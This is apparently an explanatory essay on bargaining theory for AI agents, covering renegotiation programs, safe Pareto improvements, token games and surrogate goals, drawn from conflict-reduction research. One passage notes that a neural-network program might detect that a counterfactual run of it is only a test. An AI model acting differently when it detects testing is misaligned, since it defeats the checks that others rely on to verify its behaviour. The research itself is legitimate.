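A result is efficient if no other result is a Pareto improvement on it. In the meeting game, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and so is any lottery between them. The worst efficient result for Ann is slot 2, which gives her 1, and the worst for Bob is slot 1, which gives him 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues follow the economist Matthew Rabin in calling this pair of payoffs, 1 and 1, the Pareto meet minimum. Slot 3 also gives each of them 1, but it is not efficient.

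They then ask what each player could safely add to the results their program accepts. Ann starts from the result the programs would otherwise reach. If it gives Bob less than his minimum, she adds results that give him exactly that minimum, provided they leave her no worse off and give her at least her own minimum. Bob does the same for Ann.

After a clash, Ann therefore adds slots 1 and 3 and the lotteries between them, all of which give Bob exactly 1. Bob adds slots 2 and 3 and the lotteries between them, all of which give Ann exactly 1. Only slot 3 is in both additions. Against the accommodating program, which would have left Ann with 2.4 and Bob with 0.8, Ann adds only results that give her at least 2.4 and Bob exactly 1. One of these is a lottery with a 70% chance of slot 1 and a 30% chance of slot 3.

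Theorem 3 in the paper applies, under four main conditions, to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their minimum. It states that if every player makes these additions, the result is another subjective equilibrium, in which everyone gets at least their minimum. The players do not have to agree beforehand on a particular improvement.

- Players are certain that programs that never renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program as they would treat its default.
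- Each player is certain that making these additions won't cause the other's program to accept less. The other program may respond only by accepting some of the added results.
- If the overlap gains results that are at least as good for everyone as the shared rule's current pick, the new pick is at least as good for everyone too.
- The range of possible results is continuous, which joint lotteries can ensure.

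The proof begins with Ann's decision whether to add results. If Bob's program accepts none of her additions, nothing changes. If it accepts some, every result added to the overlap is at least as good for both players as the one they would otherwise have reached. By the third condition, the shared rule then picks a result at least as good for Ann as before. She therefore never expects to do worse by adding results, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. If both add results, their additions always share one that gives each player at least the minimum.

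As with Proposition 2, the players may gain nothing on average from the additions, so DiGiovanni and colleagues have to assume that players make any addition that doesn't leave them worse off.

### Why players may refuse anything better

Ann and Bob could do better than slot 3 after a clash, since a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is worth 2 to each. But Ann takes a risk if her program accepts results that give Bob more than his minimum. Suppose her program would accept slot 2 after a clash, and Bob's would otherwise have accepted slot 1. Bob can remove slot 1 from the results his program accepts and get 3 instead of 1, while Ann gets 1 instead of 3. The second condition of the theorem would then be unreasonable, because Bob would gain by accepting fewer results.

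More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. In the longer version of the paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that renegotiate many times, with each round starting from the result of the last. Their Proposition 5 shows that even if every round makes both players better off, they can finish barely above the minimum. This can happen if each thinks the other will probably concede almost everything by the last round. Neither Ann nor Bob then sees a reason to offer the other more than, say, 1.01. They improve slightly in every round and finish with about 1.01 each.

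The guarantee can be much weaker in other games. Macé and colleagues describe two countries that can either divide a territory worth 100 however they like or fight a war in which each loses 50 on average. The worst efficient result for either country is to give up the whole territory, so the method guarantees that neither will do worse than 0 but does not guarantee either any land.

If conflict is less destructive, the method may guarantee nothing new. In the earlier example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource worth 100, and a fight leaves each with 10. If they could divide the resource in any way, the method would guarantee each AI only 0, which is less than it would get from fighting. If the only possible splits were 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60, each would be guaranteed 40. The method is therefore best suited to conflicts where both sides would rather surrender completely than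 fight, such as a war that would annihilate them both.

### Whether a cushion leads to higher demands

Making a clash less harmful may encourage players to risk one, as insurance can encourage carelessness. In the meeting game, suppose Bob thinks there is a one in five chance that Ann will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 2 is worth 0.6 to him on average, so he accepts slot 1, which gives him 1 and Ann 3. If he expects any clash to end at slot 3, insisting is worth 1.4, so he insists. If Ann insists too, they meet at slot 3, where Bob still gets 1 but Ann gets 1 instead of 3.

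This does not contradict the theorem. Once Bob has decided to insist, Ann is better off with slot 3 than with no meeting, so she is right to renegotiate. She loses because Bob knew in advance that she would renegotiate.

A slightly worse fallback would do little to discourage Bob from insisting. Suppose that after a clash they had a nine in ten chance of slot 3 and otherwise did not meet. Bob would then give way if he were certain Ann would insist, because a clash would be worth only 0.9 to him. But he would insist if he thought there was more than about a one in 21 chance that she would give way.

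Players who foresee this problem may agree to renegotiate only with opponents whose demands have not gone up as a result. DiGiovanni describes two ways to define this requirement.

- Participation independence means that an agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had not taken part in the renegotiation.
- Foreknowledge independence means that the demands are the same as they would have been if the agent had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part.

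An agent can meet the first requirement and fail the second. DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would not. Similarly, Bob's program insists on slot 2 whatever Ann's program does, but he would have accepted slot 1 if he had known she would not renegotiate.

In the model by DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same default demand whether or not the other side renegotiates. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this is enough for each player to prefer renegotiation. However, players can still raise their demands because they expect renegotiation to make a clash less harmful.

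Foreknowledge independence would prevent an AI from raising its demands because it expects renegotiation to soften any clash, but researchers have not settled whether this condition is necessary. The main argument for it is that some opponents may refuse to renegotiate, and an AI that has raised its demands is more likely to end up in a real conflict with them. DiGiovanni finds the precise argument less clear than the one for participation independence, and plans to look for realistic cases where the difference matters.

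### An offer that Bob could exploit

Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in the theorem's second condition. Suppose Ann's program originally accepts only slot 1 after a clash. Bob's program also accepts slot 1, because he would otherwise get nothing, so Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1.

If Ann's program makes the additions described above, Bob can change his program to refuse slot 1 from any program that makes them. Ann's program then adds slot 3 because the two would otherwise fail to agree, and they meet in that slot. Bob's payoff is still 1, as it would have been in slot 1, and the same refusal might get him slot 2 against an opponent more willing to concede. Ann's payoff falls from 3 to 1. The theorem assumes that Ann is certain Bob will not make this change, but her offer of slot 3 removes his reason not to.

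The likely fix is for Ann's program to add slot 3 only if Bob's program had not become more demanding because of the offer. If Bob dropped slot 1 in response to the offer, he would get 0 instead of 1. DiGiovanni thinks this should be straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

A similar argument supports the assumption that opponents who never renegotiate won't punish those who do. If Ann withholds her offer from anyone who bargains harder against programs that renegotiate, Bob would lose the offer by bargaining harder. But Bob might look only at whether her program renegotiates, for fear that responding to its details would let her exploit him. If he took any willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness, he might demand more from every program that renegotiates, including Ann's.

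Macé and colleagues described the assumptions about beliefs as "mild" in 2024. Since July 2026 they have called them "arguably strong".

### What the programs need to know about each other

The theory assumes that each program can read the other's code perfectly and recognise whether it is a renegotiation program. Recognising one would be easiest if everyone filled in a standard template, with one space for the default program and another for the results it accepts. The simple version then only needs to run the other side's default, so the default could be a large neural network that nobody fully understands. But a shared computer would have to run both networks with the same instructions and private information they would use in the real negotiation.

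For a conditional offer, Ann's program must also determine what Bob's program would have accepted without the offer, to check whether the offer has made Bob more demanding. This might be clear from the code if Bob's program is short. If it is a neural network, the only way to find out may be to run it again on a different version of Ann's program, and the network might detect that this version is only a test.

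Each side must also know what every result is worth to the other, because otherwise a program could not tell which results were improvements. Macé and colleagues believe the method could be extended to players with private information, using commitments to disclose it under certain conditions.

The model also requires a submission deadline. If Bob could read Ann's finished program before writing his own, his demand could depend on whether she would renegotiate, so participation independence would no longer hold automatically. In unpublished work, the same researchers argue that the method can still work when players move in turn, but only under stronger assumptions. Each program would use the default it would have used if the other side had refused to renegotiate, and would renegotiate only with programs that did the same. DiGiovanni says the details need more checking, because an agent that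 expects to influence others may announce its commitment early.

Some negotiations outside computing come close to these conditions. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could pass climate laws that take effect only if other countries' laws contain certain terms. Each law would be public and fairly short, but legislatures rarely vote at the same time and can usually amend laws later.

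### A limit that the players cannot reopen

In most of the earlier cases, the parties renegotiated after a problem appeared and could choose any terms that both would accept. That freedom weakened their threats. In Chicken, for example, a driver could defy a threat and then renegotiate to get a payoff of 3, instead of swerving and getting 1.

Renegotiation programs set the terms in advance and can make them much less generous. The Pareto meet minimum in that game is 1 for each driver. If a clash led to this result instead of a crash worth -9, a driver who defied a threat would do no better than one who swerved. Likewise, Bob gets 1 from slot 3 after a clash, no more than if he had let Ann have slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore expect that players can offer the minimum without weakening their bargaining position, as long as the offer does not lead their opponents to raise their demands.

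But under this limit, both sides could still gain by renegotiating further. To average exactly 1 each in Chicken, the drivers would have to accept a one in six chance of crashing and settle for 3 each the rest of the time. Once their demands had clashed, both would want to remove the chance of a crash. Ann and Bob would also prefer a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 to meeting at slot 3.

If Ann and Bob can phone each other afterwards and agree to the coin toss, Bob expects 2 from a clash and only 1 from giving way. He will insist on slot 2 even if he is certain Ann will insist on slot 1. The limit on renegotiation is therefore also a commitment, and the players can undermine it by renegotiating in the ordinary way, as Dewatripont's firm and workers did with their contract.

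The model avoids this because the programs act as soon as both players submit them, and nobody can change the result. A computer that ran both programs and immediately carried out an irreversible decision would come close to the model. A meeting is easy to rebook, so Ann and Bob could not rely on the limit unless something stopped them from changing the time.

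## Safe Pareto improvements: agreeing beforehand to make conflict less costly

A renegotiation program keeps a player's demand and changes only what happens if the players' demands are incompatible. Players could also agree, before anyone makes a demand, to play a less destructive game that rewards the same choices as the original. Each could then expect everyone to behave as they would have in the original game and nobody to end up worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in this form.

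In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or give it up, and can send its army or only its leader. If both send armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Without armies there would be no war, but an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country is better off sending its army whatever the other does.

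Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The parliaments cannot predict what the commissions will do or even put a probability on war. They therefore cannot tell whether a compromise, such as tossing a coin for the desert, would be better than letting the commissions decide.

They can still prevent the war. Both parliaments tell their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. Each commission then faces the same choice and rewards as before. If both commissions would have sent armies to demand the desert, both leaders now demand it without armies, and nobody fights. If one commission would have given way, it still does. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would be easy to invade.

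### What makes the improvement safe

A change to a game is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as they would have in the original game. The players don't need to know how their delegates would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about the delegates.

- Delegates never choose a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other player does. Removing a dominated action does not change how they play the rest of the game.
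- Once the dominated actions are gone, delegates play games with the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure if their actions correspond one to one and each player's payoffs in one game equal that player's payoffs in the other, multiplied by a fixed positive number and with a fixed amount added.

In the desert example, the unarmed options are dominated, so only the armed ones matter in the original game. The reduced game has the same structure as the one the parliaments set for their commissions.

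The second assumption may not hold because people often choose an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoffs. Schelling called such options focal points. Two generals might behave differently from two diplomats even if the payoffs were the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as part of the problem, so that the assumption would apply only if the context carried over to the new game.

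Requiring safety also rules out some deals that would help both players on average. Suppose a game gives the first player 4 and the second 0 half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Each player averages 2, so both would gain on average from a deal that guaranteed each of them 3. But the deal is not safe, because whichever player would have received 4 now receives 3. If the outcome of 4 and 0 is efficient, a safe improvement must leave it unchanged.

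A game may also have several safe improvements. If one version of the desert agreement let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully after a clash, the two countries would disagree about which version to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a country can avoid this dispute by accepting whichever safe improvement the other demands, as long as that improvement cannot itself be safely improved. The country would give up its preferred version but still avoid the war.

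### Giving an AI something harmless to protect

The idea began as a way to deal with threats against a single agent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann (2017) introduced the term "surrogate goal" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something it previously had no reason to value, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that instead of what it originally valued.

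Suppose an AI looks after records worth 100 to a company. A criminal threatens to delete them unless the AI pays 30. The AI pays such demands 60% of the time, and carrying out the threat would cost the criminal 5. The AI now adopts the surrogate goal of protecting a worthless decoy file and is just as likely to pay when someone threatens the decoy. Deleting the decoy would cost the criminal only 4.

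| Target of the threat | Criminal's average gain | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 16 | 58 |
| Decoy file | 16.4 | 18 |

The criminal does slightly better by threatening the decoy, and the company's loss falls by 40. The criminal's demand and the AI's willingness to pay stay the same, so neither side gains bargaining power.

The AI must be committed to the surrogate goal here, but the two sides don't have to agree to it. Once the criminal has threatened the decoy, the company would prefer the AI to refuse, because the decoy is worth nothing. A criminal who expects the company to override the AI will threaten the records instead. The company therefore has to be unable or unwilling to renege on the surrogate goal.

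Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) identifies private information as one of the main obstacles, because the two sides may not know how a threat against the surrogate compares with one against the original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the target could make up for a threatener's doubts by responding more generously to threats against the surrogate. In the example, the AI might respond to a threat against the decoy as it would to one against the records, even if the criminal lost much less than 4 by deleting the decoy.

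### Announcements instead of delegates

The desert agreement works only if each country can verify that the other's commission treats a clash between leaders as a war, which requires insight into how the commission makes decisions. Verification would be even harder if the countries' own leaders were choosing, since nobody can inspect their preferences.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a workshop paper later published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for agreements that need only promises that others can later check were kept. A court or a concern for reputation could then enforce these promises. In one kind of agreement, the players promise not to take certain actions. In another, they play a token game, in which they announce actions, for example by writing them on paper and turning the papers over together. The announcements have no effect in themselves,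 but the players have promised to translate each possible result into particular real actions.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Each country may expect to be the one that gets 5, but the most they can get between them is 7, so no division would satisfy both. They can still agree to a token game in which the winner gets 5 and the loser gets 2. They produce these payoffs with a lottery between two arrangements, each worth 8 to a different country and -1 to the other. The token winner has a two-thirds chance of getting the 8.

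The players make their own decisions throughout, so nobody has to inspect a delegate. They only have to check that the other side took the actions the announcements required.

### Chicken with a softer crash

The Chicken payoffs used earlier come from a later paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, which also lets the second driver Concede. This gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0, whatever the first driver does. Conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so by default the second driver would not choose it. But it gives the drivers a total of 8, compared with at most 6 otherwise, and they can share this if one can pay the other.

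They agree on a token game in which each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This moves every payoff halfway towards 5, the most either driver could get in the original game without conceding.

| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 | Hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash; otherwise both swerve |
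| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second driver concedes; first driver pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second driver concedes; first driver pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second driver concedes; first driver pays 4 |

Every result is at least as good for both drivers as the one it replaces, and the drivers have no reason to behave differently. In the original game, a driver does better by daring only if the other driver's chance of daring is below one in six. In the token game, if that chance is *p*, Dare is worth 5 − 7*p* and Swerve is worth 4 − *p*, so the threshold is still one in six.

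This is why the drivers don't agree to avoid the crash altogether. If a clash did no harm, daring would become more attractive and the drivers would no longer play as they did before. The new game keeps the clash bad enough, relative to the other results, to discourage daring exactly as much as the original did.

The numbers apply only if the agreement does not change what the drivers care about. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this condition may not hold in Chicken itself, where drivers win their friends' admiration by taking a serious risk. An agreement that reduced the risk might also reduce the admiration.

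### What payments and outside bettors add

The ordinary game of Chicken, without the option to concede, shows how restrictive the method is. When one driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, their payoffs already add up to 6, the highest total available. Neither driver can then do better without making the other worse off, so a safe improvement has to leave the payoffs of 5 and 1 unchanged for both drivers. But a rule that multiplies every payoff by one number and adds another can leave two different payoffs unchanged only if it leaves all of them unchanged. The crash payoff therefore stays at -9, even if the drivers can pay each other.

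Payments help if the game is slightly asymmetric. Suppose the first driver gets 6 instead of 5 for winning, so the highest total is 7. If the second driver wins, the original payoffs of 1 and 5 total only 6. The drivers can instead agree that the first driver wins and pays the second 4, which leaves them with 2 and 5. In the best token game of this kind, the second driver's payoffs stay the same and each of the first driver's payoffs *v* becomes 0.8*v* + 1.2, so the first driver loses 6 instead of 9 in a crash.

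The ability to destroy value can also make a safe improvement possible. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, one result gives the first player 4 and the second player 0. A safe improvement has to raise the first player's payoff there and leave the second player's at 0, but no combination of actions does this. The players can instead agree to take actions worth 5 to each of them, after which the second player destroys their own 5. If a safe improvement in a two-player game depends on this ability, however, only one player can gain from it.

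A more powerful method involves an outside bettor. In ordinary Chicken, the drivers promise to take actions worth 6 in total, whatever they announce in the token game. If both announce Dare, they owe 24 to the holder of a security, which leaves them with -9 each, the same as after a crash. After any other announcements, they owe the holder nothing and pay each other to reproduce the original payoffs. Before playing, they sell the security to the bettor and split the proceeds.

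A bettor who expects each driver to dare one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both behave alike, would value the security at 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds. Each driver then gains one-third whatever happens. The arrangement is the reverse of insurance, since the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay after a bad result. The drivers don't need to agree on how likely a clash is, but the bettor has to estimate it.

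The sale must not affect how the drivers play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, because they could otherwise raise the price by committing to play recklessly. The bettor must also be unable to influence the drivers. A third party holds the money until the game is over, so that the drivers cannot learn from the price what the bettor expects. If no outsider will bet, two separate pairs of players can exchange their securities.

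### How often safe improvements exist

To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs between 0 and 1. They left out the outside-bettor method because it yields an improvement in almost any game where some possible result wastes value. The table gives the share of games in which each of the other methods produced a safe improvement, and the average increase in the players' joint payoff, assuming that every result left after removing dominated actions was equally likely.

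| Method | Safe improvement exists | Both players can gain | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a single result | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single result with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Delegates with changed goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Delegates with changed goals and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with destruction of value | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
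| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments do far better than the other approaches, but in 71% of the games where they work, only one player can gain. The other player would have no reason to object, but no reason to make the effort either.

Payments also give the players more to disagree about. With delegates and no payments, the two players nearly always liked the same improvement best, but with token games and payments, they did so in only 37% of the games where both could gain.

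Random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real conflicts allow safe improvements. Disputes over territory or money usually have a particular structure, and negotiators can sometimes invent new options, such as conceding in return for payment. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

### Why a softened clash must stay closed

In the token game for Chicken, a clash gives each driver -2, even though an outcome worth 4 to each is available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume binding commitments, so their drivers have to accept the lottery that may end in a crash. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses their numbers to find out what happens if the drivers can change the agreement after announcing their actions.

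Suppose both announce Dare. Each would rather have 4 than -2, so they agree to act as though both had announced Swerve. If they expect to do this every time, the payoffs change as follows.

| Announcements | Token game as agreed | Token game with every clash reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | -2, -2 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

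If the other driver dares, daring now yields 4 and swerving yields 3. If the other driver swerves, daring yields 5 and swerving yields 4. Daring is better in both cases, so both drivers announce Dare, renegotiate the clash and end with 4 each. A driver who would have won 5 in the original game loses 1 by agreeing to the token game, so the agreement is no longer a safe Pareto improvement, even though the final renegotiation helps both drivers when they agree to it.

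The same thing happens even if reopening sometimes fails, as long as it succeeds more than five times in six. The threshold is the same in ordinary Chicken because the token game preserves the structure of the original.

Whether anyone loses depends on what would have happened without the token game. If the drivers would have renegotiated a real clash too and settled for 3 each, the token game raises their payoffs from 3 to 4. The danger is that the token game may be easier to renegotiate than a real clash, and can even create an opportunity to renegotiate where there was none, because it separates the clash from its consequences. Drivers about to collide have only seconds to negotiate, while drivers who have turned over pieces of paper have not started their engines and can discuss the result for as long as they like.

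Promises that others can check afterwards offer little protection against this. An observer can see that the drivers did not hold the lottery, but neither driver will complain, and courts generally let two parties change their contract if both consent. The drivers' reputations may not suffer either, since most observers would be glad they avoided a possible crash. Agreements to destroy value have the same weakness, because the player who is due to destroy 5 can offer the other a small share to call it off.

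Oesterheld and Conitzer nearly address this problem when they discuss their assumptions. They say that in most games, the assumption about dominated actions requires delegates who cannot make further commitments, appoint their own delegates or play repeatedly. A delegate who could reopen a clash would be making a further commitment.

Their desert agreement is less open to renegotiation after the leaders clash, because the countries have already avoided the war and have no waste left to remove. But the commissions must still regard the clash as a disaster. If they could settle it between themselves, or if their parliaments told them in advance that it did not matter, each commission would have less reason to give way and might demand the desert more often.

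An improvement can resist renegotiation if somebody benefits from whatever the players still lose in a clash, as the outside bettor does. After both drivers announce Dare, they owe the bettor 24, and the bettor will not accept less. The three have a total of 6 whatever the drivers announced, so no new agreement could make all of them better off. By contrast, the outsider in Schelling's house-buying example would collect nothing if the buyer gave up on the more expensive purchase, so a small payment was enough to persuade the outsider to release the buyer.

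This protection fails if the drivers cannot pay the 24, or if they secretly agree on what to announce before the token game starts. A bettor who suspected such an agreement would pay little for the security.

A simulated war, which the Center on Long-Term Risk gives as an example of a safe improvement, is another arrangement that leaves less waste to remove. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, and if they fail to agree, they follow the result of a simulation instead of fighting. Once the simulation has produced a winner, any change that helps one side would hurt the other. The loser could still renege, but if the simulation was accurate, that side would probably lose the real war too, and suffer the damage of fighting it. Settling disputes by single combat is a historical precedent, though the Center warns of important differences.

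However, if both AIs expect to negotiate a compromise before the simulation runs, and raise their demands because of it, they must not negotiate one. Renegotiation programs have the same problem when they replace a crash with the Pareto meet minimum and the players can then agree on something better.

### Better than the default, but not necessarily the best choice

Even a perfectly enforced safe Pareto improvement may not be a player's best choice. The theory compares the improved game with the default way of playing the original, but not with everything else the players could do. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this problem, which Oesterheld regards as a gap in the theory's case for using such improvements, including surrogate goals.

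In the Chicken example, if the drivers would otherwise have followed the equilibrium in which each dares one time in six, the token game raises each driver's average payoff from 2.67 to 3.83. But if the first driver could throw the steering wheel out of the window before the second had a chance to respond, the second would swerve and the first would get 5. The first driver might therefore reject the token game. The game is safe in the sense that it improves on every result of the default, but this driver may not intend to follow the default.

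Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar objection to safe improvements that only one player needs to commit to. If only one player can make commitments, that player might instead commit to the most profitable action and leave the other to respond as best they can. They reply that the other player may not give in. When one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or refuse, a responder who cared only about money would accept even a tiny share, but in experiments people often agree on an equal split. A player may also want a reputation for resisting coercion, whereas a reputation for accepting safe improvements does no harm.

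This makes seizing the advantage riskier but does not show that it is always a mistake. A more general reply is to look for an improvement that works whatever the players had planned to do, including throwing out the steering wheel. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation programs for this purpose. A driver who planned to commit to Dare can still do so, and adds only an instruction for making a clash less harmful.

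This reply narrows the gap Oesterheld describes, which concerns whether the players have compared the improvement with enough alternatives. But a player may still refuse the improvement for fear that opponents will bargain harder against anyone who accepts it. The Center treats whether each player has a reason to adopt the improvement as a separate question.

Another suggested reply is to have the agent adopt a surrogate goal first and only then decide what other commitments to make. It would choose those commitments as an agent that really cared about the surrogate, so it would not be tempted to take more risks just because the threats were harmless. But this would work only if the agent made the decisions in that order.

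### Improvements that early commitments rule out

An agent that makes its bargaining commitments first may lose the chance to use a surrogate goal later. Suppose an AI knows that it will soon start protecting a decoy file. If it fixes its policy on threats before then, it risks little by being stubborn, since it expects any deleted file to be worthless. The people it bargains with may foresee this and refuse to threaten the decoy. Oesterheld gives a longer-term version, in which someone plans to wait 20 years and then hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal. It would be a problem if knowing that the goal would protect them changed how they behaved in the meantime.

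The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this incentive lock-out, because the agents could still adopt the improvement but no longer have a reason to. In implementation lock-out, an earlier commitment prevents them from adopting the improvement. For example, an AI might be barred from changing its values without human permission when no humans are left to ask.

In Chicken, a driver who has irreversibly committed to going straight cannot carry out the token game, because the lottery after a clash may require both drivers to swerve. If both drivers have made this commitment, they will crash even though both would prefer the lottery. They could have kept the lottery available by committing to go straight unless both agreed to the token game.

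Waiting to adopt a safe improvement can be risky. The Center is unsure whether agents will still have a reason to accept safe improvements if one of them commits before the others. If they won't, an AI that delays its own commitment may lose the opportunity when another agent commits first. A conflict might also break out before anyone has adopted an improvement. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to rely on this. It plans to collect scenarios in which early decisions rule out safe improvements and turn those scenarios into a checklist for developers and AI systems.

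An exception that is too broad can undo the improvement it was meant to protect. If the drivers' commitments let them switch to any plan that both prefer, they can adopt the token game, but they can also abandon its lottery after a clash. In that case, both will announce Dare. If the exception covers only the token game and expires once they have made their announcements, they can adopt the game but can't renegotiate it after announcing.
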